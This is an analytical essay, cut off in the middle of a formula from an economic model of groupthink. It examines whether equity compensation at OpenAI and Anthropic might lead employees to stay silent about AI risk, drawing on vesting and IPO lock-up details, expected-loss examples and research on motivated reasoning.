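# Company shares as a reason for AI employees to stay silent about risk

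## How AI companies pay staff in shares, and how that could keep them quiet

Companies that develop advanced AI, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), pay their staff partly in cash and partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights whose value follows the share price. Both companies employ people who think the technology could do great harm, through misuse or because its makers lose control of it, and some of those people have the job of assessing that risk. If they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, and the company delays or cancels the release, revenue is also delayed or lost and the shares are probably worth less. An employee who raises the alarm may therefore be arguing for a decision that would reduce their own wealth.

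Staff who hold shares in their AI company have a conflict of interest, because their private gain could pull against the judgement their role requires. Many people with such a conflict do their jobs honestly, so the conflict alone proves little. It matters if it leads staff to keep concerns about risk to themselves, or stops them from forming those concerns in the first place. The sums are large. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. How much that money influences any one employee depends on the terms on which they hold their shares.

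### What staff receive

The classic form of share pay is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it. An option to buy at $20 is worth $10 to use when the share price is $30, but nothing to use if the price then falls by a third to $20. By the late 1990s, options for ordinary staff were common at technology companies and rare elsewhere. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) used a US government survey to estimate that 2.7% of American workplaces granted options to anyone but their owners in 1999. At firms that did, the options came to about a quarter of wages.

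A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a company's promise to give an employee a share at a later date if they still work there. The employee pays nothing for the share, so the RSU has some value as long as the share does, and that value falls in proportion to the share price.

For some time, OpenAI used neither. A nonprofit controlled its business, and staff received "profit participation units", which Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* compared to an existing kind of claim on a company's profits. Outside investors also held claims on profits, but anything above 100 times their original investment would have gone to the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a simpler corporate structure, which Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the caps are gone and that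 employees now hold regular equity alongside investors. The old units became common stock and newer grants are often RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* by Aspiriant, a wealth-management firm that hopes to advise OpenAI employees. An employee's stake, the total value of the equity they hold, therefore now follows OpenAI's valuation (the price investors put on the whole company), much as it would at any other technology firm.

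### Vesting

Employees come to own a grant in portions, commonly over four years, through a process called vesting. Those who leave or are dismissed normally lose whatever has not vested. At most startups, nothing vests in the first year, and then a quarter of the grant vests at once. This waiting period is called the cliff, and Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes it as a device startups have used for decades to keep people from leaving. Many companies add new grants over time, so even a long-serving employee tends to have something unvested.

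OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end the cliff altogether. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the purpose was to let new employees "take risks without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, then head of applications, gave staff this reason. She presumably meant risky projects, not public warnings. Still, OpenAI was acting on the belief that people grow cautious when dismissal would cost them equity. The change removes only the initial wait, so someone two years into a four-year grant has as much to lose as before.

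### Turning shares into money

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them and staff usually need the company's permission. Until they can sell, employees may hold shares worth millions on paper and still live on their salary. Some companies therefore arrange a tender offer, in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. Aspiriant, a financial adviser, warns OpenAI employees that eligibility rules apply and that they may get only a few weeks to decide. Aspiriant is looking for clients and so has reason to stress the urgency, but the company does control whether a sale happens and who may take part.

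Limits on selling shares loosen gradually after a listing, which is the first sale of a company's shares on a public stock market (an initial public offering, or IPO). For a period afterwards, called the lock-up, staff can sell only some of their shares or none at all. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Initial Public Offerings Lockup Agreements*, and they also bind employees' friends and family.

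Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, chose to release shares for sale in stages. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (2026). This also applied to former employees, directors and officers, but not to the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists possible further releases of restricted shares 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, the document that sets out the terms for investors. The last of these dates is 2 February 2027. A much larger release, of 1.7 billion shares, follows the company's annual results, and more shares are released after each later earnings report, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

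For most of a year, Anthropic's staff will be able to see the price of their shares every day but sell only some of them. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth. Staff who sold the full tenth they were allowed to sell on the first morning still bore that fall on the other nine-tenths. MarketWatch warns that the price may fall further if holders sell as more shares come out of the lock-up.

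### Three ways a stake could produce silence

Equity could lead an employee who finds something worrying about a model to say nothing in three ways. The employee may fear that speaking up would lower the share price, they may fear being dismissed and losing equity, or holding equity may have influenced what they believe about the risk. People who discuss the problem often conflate these, though each predicts different behaviour.

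A warning about risk might lower the company's share price by leading to a delayed release, an official inquiry or a week of bad press. Every share the employee holds would then lose value, vested or not, and leaving the company would not help unless they also sold. Some evidence from other industries suggests that accusations by insiders can lower share prices. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) studied companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial misdeeds. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.8% over five days, after adjusting for market movements, and by 7.3% where the accusation was of manipulating reported earnings.

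Equity can also give its owner a reason to speak. A disaster would hurt the share price more than a delay, so a long-term shareholder who expects a disaster ought to want it reported early, at least inside the company. But this incentive is limited, because a share's price cannot fall below zero, however bad the disaster, and harm to people outside the company lowers the price only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

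A company, or just an annoyed manager, can fire an employee for speaking out. The employee then loses any unvested shares, even if the share price doesn't move. Someone who resigns in order to speak freely loses them too.

In both cases the employee deliberately stays silent about a concern. The effect on belief is harder to see. An employee with a large stake might examine the same worrying result and decide that it was a quirk of the test. This would be motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The employee would then see no concern to report. Experimenters have tested whether money affects people's judgement in this way. Legal protection against dismissal can help an employee who is afraid to speak up, but not one who is sincerely unworried.

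### An invented employee

The two motives for deliberate silence can differ greatly, as in this hypothetical case. An engineer with $14 million in equity, $10 million of it vested, is thinking of warning the public about a model.

Suppose the warning carries a 30% chance of dismissal, in which case she would lose the unvested $4 million. Her expected loss from dismissal is $1.2 million. Suppose it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pause in development, and that a pause would take 30%, or $4.2 million, off the value of her whole $14 million stake. Her expected loss from a pause is $4,200. The expected loss from dismissal is nearly 300 times as large, so if she stays quiet for financial reasons, she is almost certainly thinking about her job rather than the share price.

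A risk evaluator, whose judgement helps decide whether a model is safe to train or release, could lose far more through the share price than an engineer with the same $14 million stake. If an unfavourable verdict from him has a 50% chance of delaying the model, and a delay would lower the value of his stake by 5%, or $700,000, his expected loss is $350,000. That is more than 80 times the engineer's expected loss from the share price, though still less than $1.2 million. But the company hired him partly to give unfavourable verdicts, and if they carry less than about a 9% chance of dismissal, his expected loss from the share price is larger than his expected loss from being dismissed.

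So the share price matters most for the few people whose word decides something, and dismissal matters most for everyone else.

Economists reached a similar view of ordinary equity pay long ago, while asking whether options make people work harder. In a large company, one employee's effort barely affects the share price, and the employee receives only a tiny share of any gain they cause. In an early draft, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) found that once a firm has about ten workers, options have trivial incentive effects on anyone below the top executives. The 2004 version allows an exception when an employee can do something that greatly affects the company's value, doing it takes them very little effort, and the company can hardly tell whether they have done it. Oyer and Schaefer had useful effort in mind, but the exception also closely fits a risk evaluator who does not mention a doubt. It does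 not fit an engineer with no say over releases, whose silence would not greatly affect the company's value.

Proposals to change how AI companies pay people tend to focus on those who evaluate risk. Adam Scholl's post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* objects that nearly everyone responsible for warning about risks stands to lose huge sums by doing so. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to how its board is chosen. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" that can elect a majority of the board.

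The invented figures leave out some things that matter. An engineer with proof of a specific concealed failure could move the share price directly. If her disclosure caused the 2.8% fall that Bowen and colleagues found on average, her stake would lose $392,000, even without a pause. (Their cases involved financial misconduct, which has a clearer bearing on profits than a general worry about AI.) The $1.2 million may be too high, since a rival might hire her and give her a new grant. Nusca describes a contest for talent that has shifted power towards sought-after staff. The $10 million she already owns exposes her to the share price, but if she can sell it, she can also afford to lose her job. During a lock-up, or between tender offers, she is still exposed but has much less of that financial security.

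### Telling the explanations apart

An employee's silence alone is weak evidence that shares are keeping them quiet. People also keep quiet out of loyalty or because they have signed confidentiality agreements, and some have looked into the danger and sincerely concluded that it is small. Better evidence comes from cases where someone's equity changes while the rest of their situation stays much the same.

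Share sales can help test whether concern about the share price keeps people quiet. If it does, risk evaluators should become more outspoken after selling their shares, even while they keep the same job, and former staff who kept their shares should be more guarded than those who sold. A public warning from someone with a large stake counts against this explanation. The evidence is strong if that person has a say over releases, but weak if she is the engineer in our example, because a loss of $4,200 was never likely to stop her.

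Some employees may stay quiet because they fear losing unvested shares if they are dismissed. Evidence for this would be people who criticised the company only after leaving, or soon after a large portion of their equity vested, and who could show that they had held the concern earlier. It would also suggest this fear if staff raised concerns in an anonymous survey that they would not raise under their own names, though they could just as easily fear for their salary or career. Comparing them with colleagues paid in cash would help. If those colleagues are just as quiet, equity is not the reason. Named employees who speak out while they have millions in unvested equity are evidence against this explanation.

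Belief is the hardest to test, because it requires knowing what people think in private. If staff with large stakes were privately as worried as comparable experts without any, that would count heavily against motivated reasoning. If they were less worried, that would be weaker evidence for it, because they may have held that view before they owned any shares. Oyer and Schaefer calculated that a somewhat cautious employee who expected the share price to rise by about 25% a year would prefer a package with options to an all-cash one that cost the employer the same. Equity pay therefore attracts people who are already optimistic about the company, and although optimism about a share price differs from optimism about safety, the two may well go together. Better evidence would come from following the same people from before they received their equity, or from an experiment that assigned the financial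 stake at random.

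## How much OpenAI and Anthropic staff stand to gain or lose

OpenAI staff sold billions of dollars' worth of their shares privately in 2025. Anthropic staff had a similar chance to sell in early 2026, but many did not, and the lock-up now covers most of their holdings.

### OpenAI's share sale

In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer. About 75 of them sold $30 million each, the most the company allowed, which made up about a third of the total. The average was just under $11 million per seller, or roughly $8 million excluding those 75.

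Someone who has received $30 million, even before tax, can afford to lose a salary and some unvested shares. If fear of dismissal had kept any of the 75 quiet, that fear should have weakened that October. Their interest in the share price may have changed much less. They sold the maximum allowed, so most of them probably still had shares.

OpenAI's shares still have no public price. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview published on 12 September 2026 that a listing now would be "ill-advised". That delays it until 2027 at the earliest, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Until then, an employee whose warning hurt the company would see the loss only in the price at the next tender offer, perhaps months later. By then, nobody could say how much of the change the warning had caused.

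### The shares Anthropic's staff kept

Anthropic held a tender offer in early 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion. Investors set aside as much as $6 billion to buy shares, but staff sold less than that, so some investors could spend only a fraction of their money. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attributes this to optimism about the company and hopes of a higher share price after a listing.

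The optimists were soon proved right. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Excluding the new money, Anthropic's valuation was about two and a half times the one used in the tender offer.

Many Anthropic employees did not sell their shares at a $350 billion valuation when they could have, so some of the staff's exposure to the share price is voluntary. An employee who expected the company to stop development for safety reasons within a year or two had a good reason to sell. Keeping the shares is therefore some evidence that they expected no such stop. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous they think the technology is, because a person can expect a disaster and also expect the company to continue development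 until it happens.

### What the $44 million average hides

Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 each in the November listing. At that price, its staff held $232 billion in shares, an average of roughly $44 million each, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*. The estimate excludes the seven cofounders.

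According to the company's filings, employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and about 1.1 billion other awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At $83 a share, using an average option gains its owner $80.09, so the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. The rough total of $235 billion is close to the published estimate.

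With a purchase price that low, the average option behaves almost exactly like a share. The share price would have to fall by more than 96% before the option became worthless.

Companies' counts of outstanding awards normally include unvested awards, which must make up a large share of the total at Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) reports that the company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. At least four in five of the present staff have therefore worked there for less than two years. On the usual four-year schedule, they cannot yet own half of their first grant.

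This changes the calculation for the hypothetical engineer in the previous section, who had $14 million in equity, $4 million of it unvested. If she had joined Anthropic in early 2025, at least $7 million would still be unvested. A 30% chance of dismissal would then cost her at least $2.1 million on average, instead of $1.2 million. Her expected loss from causing a pause would still be $4,200.

The average also says little about what a typical employee holds, because a few hundred people own so much. Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, made the estimates that Firoz reports:

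| Value of stake at the listing | Employees (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 600 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2,200 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 2,300 |
| Under $1 million | 200 |

The top 600 people hold at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total. The 2,500 people in the bottom two rows, nearly half the staff, hold at most about a tenth of it. The median employee has a little over $10 million, so the engineer with $14 million is more typical than someone with $44 million.

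Hill's founder, Andrew Benson, says that joining early affected an employee's wealth more than seniority did, and that people who joined in 2023 or 2024 may have done far better than senior staff who arrived in 2026. The people with the most money at stake are therefore not always those with the most say over a release. Suppose an early engineer holds $150 million in shares and, as before, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pause that takes 30% off the price. Her expected loss is $45,000. A risk evaluator hired this year holds $8 million, and his unfavourable verdict would have a 50% chance of causing a delay that takes 5% off the price. His expected loss is $200,000, more than four times hers, so he has more reason to worry about the share price even though his holding is about a twentieth the size.

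Four days after the listing, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cited an analysis by the financier Steve Rattner that put the combined holdings at about $433 billion. This is much larger than the staff's $232 billion because it includes the cofounders and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17 instead of $83. At $83, the cofounders held about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together, which brings the total with staff to $371 billion. Adjusting for the 17% higher share price gives about $435 billion, close to Rattner's figure.

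The article's headline is misleading in describing this sum as an "overnight" gain for staff, because they already owned the equity and investors had valued the company at nearly a trillion dollars in May. $232 billion is the better figure for considering what keeps ordinary staff quiet. The cofounders are in a different position because they control the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

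### What they can sell, and when

Anthropic staff may sell 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and a further 35% once the company has reported its results for 2026. Someone with the average $44 million could therefore sell $4.4 million at once and $15.4 million in early 2027, before tax and at the listing price. They could sell the remaining $24.2 million only in later releases. An employee can sell only what has vested, so many recent hires will have less to sell than these percentages suggest.

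The first-day release covered up to 315 million shares, and MarketWatch points out that nobody outside the company yet knows how many were sold. The four releases due by 2 February cover up to 1.3 billion more shares from various holders. If staff own some of those shares, their exposure will shrink sooner.

An employee with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million worth on the first morning of trading, enough to live on for years after a dismissal. The other $9 million would still rise and fall with the share price. The listing has therefore reduced long-serving employees' fear of dismissal more than their interest in the share price. Most staff are recent hires, though, and dismissal would still cost them a lot.

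Insider-trading law makes it hard for a worried employee to sell their shares before giving a warning, since it generally forbids people from trading on important information about their company that the public does not have. A risk evaluator who has just found a serious fault in a model may have such information.

In July 2026, Anthropic was considering a rule that would have staff sell shares on schedules fixed in advance, according to 茄子 (2026), in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Each employee would set the dates, amounts and prices, and the sales would go ahead whatever the employee learned later. The company reportedly wanted to keep sharing information freely among its staff after the listing without exposing them to accusations of insider trading. Its managers and advisers had not yet made a decision.

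A rule that staff must sell shares on fixed schedules would have a mixed effect on silence. Without it, an employee who wants to stay free to sell has a reason to avoid learning about alarming results. But the rule would also stop a worried employee from selling faster to have less to lose by speaking out.

Anthropic staff can do little with their shares to make the company more cautious. Anthropic said in its registration statement that a company organised by the cofounders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees also receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain questions. The trust that elects most of the board is a separate check, but owning shares gives staff no control over it.

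### How far the price moves anyway

Anthropic's share price moved far more in its first weeks than most warnings could plausibly move it. The table shows how this changed the value of the average stake, treated for simplicity as 530,000 ordinary shares.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the average stake |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, price set for the listing | $83.00 | $44.0 million |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $59.1 million |
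| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $51.5 million |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $46.8 million |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $43.4 million |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $48.7 million |

The average holder's stake was worth about $8 million less at the close on 24 November than at the end of the first day. The price touched $75.61 during that session (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The shares then rose 10.98% on Friday 4 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*), adding nearly $5 million to the average stake.

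(Share prices are a safer guide here than the totals in headlines. For the close of the first day, Cameron gives a market value of $1.27 trillion, while Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives about $1.76 trillion. The higher figure probably counts options and other promised shares as well as those already issued.)

Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blames the November fall on Anthropic's two classes of share, rising yields on US government bonds and a profit gap. MarketWatch stresses the huge number of shares still to be released. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the fall "the real price discovery", presumably meaning that first-day excitement had made the earlier price unreliable. Explanations for a few days' trading are often guesswork, but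 none of these commentators blamed a safety warning, although protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing.

The average fall that Bowen and colleagues found after public accusations of financial misconduct, 2.8%, would take about $1.2 million off the average Anthropic stake. The rise on 4 December was about four times as large. Swings of this size make such a loss hard to see. Colleagues would struggle to show that a particular warning had cost them money, and the person who gave it might never find out. The incentive to stay quiet remains, because an employee who expects to lose $1.2 million by speaking expects to be that much poorer than if they had stayed quiet, whichever way the market goes.

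Investors may also already know most of what a general warning contains. Anthropic's prospectus said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan notes, and investors bought the shares anyway. An employee who says the same in public is repeating a disclosed risk, whereas one with proof of a concealed fault could give investors new information.

One recent episode suggests that talk of slowing down can move share prices. The same day as Altman's interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. AI-related shares around the world fell the following Monday, and Randall reports that investors were worried about an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic had no public share price then, so the effect on its staff's stakes is unknown. Any loss of value did not last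 long enough to hurt the listing, for which the company proposed a price of $70 to $78 in November and then got $83.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would react badly to such appeals unless the companies actually stopped buying computing power and training models. If he is right, the share price gives staff little reason to avoid talking about danger in general, but more reason to avoid findings that would oblige the company to act. Producing such findings is a risk evaluator's job.

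### The interview question

Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that the sums of money on offer make it harder for Anthropic to keep people who are committed to its mission. Anthropic's interviewers also ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result, according to an Axios report cited by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

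One candidate described the interview on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum. "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy," the candidate wrote, adding that they wanted to do good while building a self-sustaining business. Most people would presumably feel the same, whether or not they said so.

The question is a weak filter. Candidates own no shares in the company when they answer, so they lose nothing by saying they would accept the stock falling to zero. They can also prepare, and Fore reports that some people pay more than $4,000 for private coaching to get hired at Anthropic. Even a sincere answer shows only whether the candidate would accept a decision to stop, and a company might never reach that decision if its staff kept the relevant findings to themselves.

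The question may still do some good. A new employee who has heard the company describe its own closure for safety reasons as a real possibility has some reason to think that managers want to hear bad news, though it is unclear how much this will matter once the employee has $10 million in equity.

Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision. These accounts don't show how much of the difficulty came from money and how much from hiring more than 4,000 people in under two years, which would strain any company's culture. Amodei also can't learn much from how few people leave. Benson thinks the rising value of their equity has discouraged employees from leaving, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone stays for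 the shares or the mission.

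## Studies of how a financial stake changes belief

The evidence on motivated reasoning comes from laboratory experiments, mostly with students, and from the behaviour of bankers and Google employees, because no AI company is likely to give shares to some recruits and cash to others at random. The experimenters could assign a financial stake at random but could afford only small sums. The bankers and Google employees had real careers and money at stake, but they had chosen their jobs rather than being assigned to them at random.

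### Two sides of one lawsuit

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of people negotiated over a traffic accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Each then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the file, and earned a $1 bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560.

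The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money, and both sides paid mock legal fees for each five minutes without a deal. If they did not agree in time, the judge's award applied.

Half the pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file. The others learned their side after reading it and making their guesses, just before negotiating. Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Those who knew their side early also made more self-serving guesses about the judge. Autor (2006) writes in his lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, that the timing no longer seems to matter after allowing for these differences in perception. People who knew their side early seem to have settled less often because they had come to believe different things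 about the case.

The bonus rewarded an accurate guess, so a motorcyclist who guessed high was probably not lying. More likely, people who already have a side discount inconvenient testimony as they read it, while people who have already made an impartial estimate find it hard to change. AI company staff are like the first group, because they receive equity when they join, before they see most of the evidence about how dangerous the company's models are.

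Having a side can bias people's judgment even when they have little or no money at stake. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to roles in a mock Supreme Court argument. More than half of those representing the petitioner, the party bringing the appeal, predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side. Students playing judges fell in between. The students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year also has a side, and may be inclined to think the model is safe even if the company pays her entirely in cash.

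In Spamann's experiment, the two sides disagreed more when students received their roles 30 minutes before the argument than when they received them five days before, before they had read anything on the law. This fits poorly with the 1995 result. If biased reading caused most of the disagreement, the students with five days should have disagreed more. Perhaps the extra time also let them discover the other side's best arguments.

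The effect is easier to reduce than one might expect. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. After reading the file, half the pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
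| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. That is discouraging for any AI company that hopes its staff can resist the influence of their shares by knowing about it. Writing a list of reasons why a model might be dangerous would probably help more than a warning about conflicts of interest. However, the experiment involved fewer than 50 pairs of students and a far simpler question.

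### Advisers who learned of a commission too late

Outside the laboratory, people with a conflict of interest rarely get a bonus for accuracy, and some of them lie. Instead of using such a bonus, *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) separated lying from self-deception by varying when advisers learned of their own financial interest.

In one study, participants recommended one of two options to a client, and recommending one of them earned the adviser a commission. Some advisers learned which option carried the commission before they judged the two, and others learned only afterwards. All of them knew by the time they made a recommendation, so advisers in both groups had the same opportunity to lie for the money. Those who learned about the commission early more often recommended the option that paid it.

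To illustrate this result with invented figures, suppose 30% of advisers would recommend an option if it carried no commission, 40% recommend it when they learn of the commission after judging the options, and 60% when they learn of it before. The rise from 30% to 40% is mostly lying, because those advisers had already judged against the option and recommended it anyway. The rise from 40% to 60% comes from advisers who wanted to favour the option while they were judging it, since both groups had the same opportunity to lie. The division is rough, because a few people may be able to talk themselves out of a judgement they have already made.

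Auditors face a similar conflict when the company they audit also pays them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* compares what people in such positions say in public with what they conclude in private, in experiments that included participants from a major accounting firm. The participants' private judgements were biased in the same direction as their public ones, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective, so they apparently believed their own assessments.

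Threats of punishment can deter a liar, but an adviser who has deceived himself doesn't think he is doing anything punishable. The remedy in *Bribing the Self*, to judge first and learn about the money later, isn't available to a risk evaluator at an AI company, because everyone there knows that a clean result is good for the shares. The nearest substitute would be for evaluators to write down, before running a test, which results would count as dangerous. They would still know what they hoped to find, but they would have less room to reinterpret a bad result.

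### Bad news and ambiguous evidence

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,714 participants in total, on which conditions make wishful thinking worse. Participants glimpsed a pattern, such as tilted stripes or coloured dots, and had to say which kind it was. Some patterns could lead to a mild electric shock or a loss of money. Participants identified those patterns correctly less often than harmless ones, and their mistakes tended towards what they would have preferred to see.

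The effect was stronger when the pattern was more ambiguous. Paying more for correct answers helped only when extra mental effort could make the pattern clearer. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* reports that the effect disappeared when the pattern signalled a possible gain of money instead of a loss. Engelmann told Neuroscience News that earlier research on wishful thinking about good outcomes had produced mixed results.

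Evidence about whether an AI model is dangerous is often ambiguous in the way these patterns were. For example, when a model misbehaves in an artificial test, evaluators have to decide whether it would do the same in ordinary use. If more testing can settle the question, giving evaluators time and rewarding accuracy should help. Otherwise, the experiments suggest that rewards for accuracy will do little.

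The difference between gains and losses may also matter for equity. A new recruit sees her shares mainly as a chance to get rich. After a few good years she has $10 million on paper, and any delay to a model could cost her part of it. If people think wishfully about losses but not gains, her judgement is more at risk now than when she joined. However, unsold shares may not feel like money she can lose, and nobody in these experiments had that much money at stake.

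Fear can also make bad news about AI unwelcome. An employee with no shares may find the idea of a catastrophe frightening enough to prefer an innocent explanation, especially if she is helping to build the system that might cause it.

### Bankers who bought houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into bonds and sold them to investors. This business, called securitisation, collapsed along with house prices. One popular explanation was that the bankers had seen the crash coming and kept quiet because their bonuses depended on continuing to sell. People now accuse AI staff of the same deliberate silence.

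Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether bankers expected a housing crash by looking at how they managed their own homes. They used public records to trace the property dealings of about 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, along with those of stock analysts and lawyers who had no special knowledge of housing. A bonus might persuade a banker to sell bonds he privately thought were worthless, but it gave him no reason to overpay for his own house. Bankers who expected a crash should have sold their homes, or at least put off buying a second home or a bigger one.

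Between 2004 and 2006, the managers on average showed no sign of timing the housing market and were no more cautious than anyone else. Some groups of them were especially aggressive in buying more property. Most of the managers evidently believed in the housing market their pay depended on, and had no private knowledge to conceal.

This is good evidence against deliberate silence as the main explanation for what happened at the banks. It is weaker evidence for motivated reasoning, because the bankers could have been wrong for ordinary reasons. House prices had risen for years, and many people outside Wall Street expected them to keep rising. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng and colleagues found that real estate lawyers, who also knew a lot about property, did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. The information needed to be cautious may therefore have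 been available to people with less interest in ignoring it. But the two professions differ in other ways, and knowing property law isn't the same as knowing about mortgage bonds.

An average can also hide a minority who did know. At an AI company, a few people who had seen the worst test results and said nothing could do great harm, even if all their colleagues were sincere.

The Anthropic employees who declined to sell their shares in early 2026 also staked their own money on the business that employed them. But selling shares would not protect them from a global catastrophe in the way that selling a house could protect a banker who expected a housing crash.

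### Optimism inside Google

Google ran internal prediction markets that let economists measure what employees believed about the company. Staff used play money to trade contracts on questions such as whether a project would finish on time, and competed for prizes. A contract pays out only if the event happens, so its price works as a forecast. If events priced at 70% happen only 60% of the time, the traders are too optimistic.

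Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied two and a half years of trading by Google employees in the company's internal prediction markets. Prices overestimated the chance of outcomes that were good for Google, and did so more on days when Google's shares were rising. Good news alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it might lead rational traders to raise their forecasts but wouldn't make those forecasts more biased.

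Google paid many of its staff partly in equity, so a rising share price made them richer. The daily pattern could mean that their stakes distorted their judgement, or, more simply, that a rising share price puts people in a good mood whether or not they own any shares. To separate these explanations, it would help to know whether the staff with the most equity reacted most strongly to the share price.

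Recent hires were on the optimistic side of the markets, which makes the effect of stakes harder to see. If the size of a stake were what mattered, one might have expected longer-serving employees to be more optimistic, since they had had more time to accumulate vested shares. Perhaps new hires join because they are enthusiastic about the company, or perhaps they haven't yet seen many of its projects run late.

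*Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010), a later study that added Ford and a third company, found that despite this bias the markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' experts, cutting the average squared error by as much as 25%. Google's optimism was the most notable flaw, but the flaws generally shrank over time, and traders with more experience and better records bet against them. A trader who thinks colleagues are too hopeful can profit by betting against them, and soon learns who was right. A risk evaluator who suspects that colleagues are too hopeful about a model gets no such reward, and may wait years for an answer.

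Cowgill and colleagues also found strong correlations between the trades of people at Google who sat within a few feet of each other, which suggests that beliefs spread between them. If one person's optimism affects the next person's, a company could be much more optimistic than its members would have been on their own.

### A model of shared denial

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou builds a mathematical model of how this might happen. In the model, people work on a joint project that may be good or bad. They first receive a warning, which each of them can accept or explain away. They then decide whether to carry on, and live for a while with hopes or fears about how the project will end. When it ends, each person receives a payoff that depends partly on what the others did.

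For one member of the group, the final payoff is:

payoff = θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × E]

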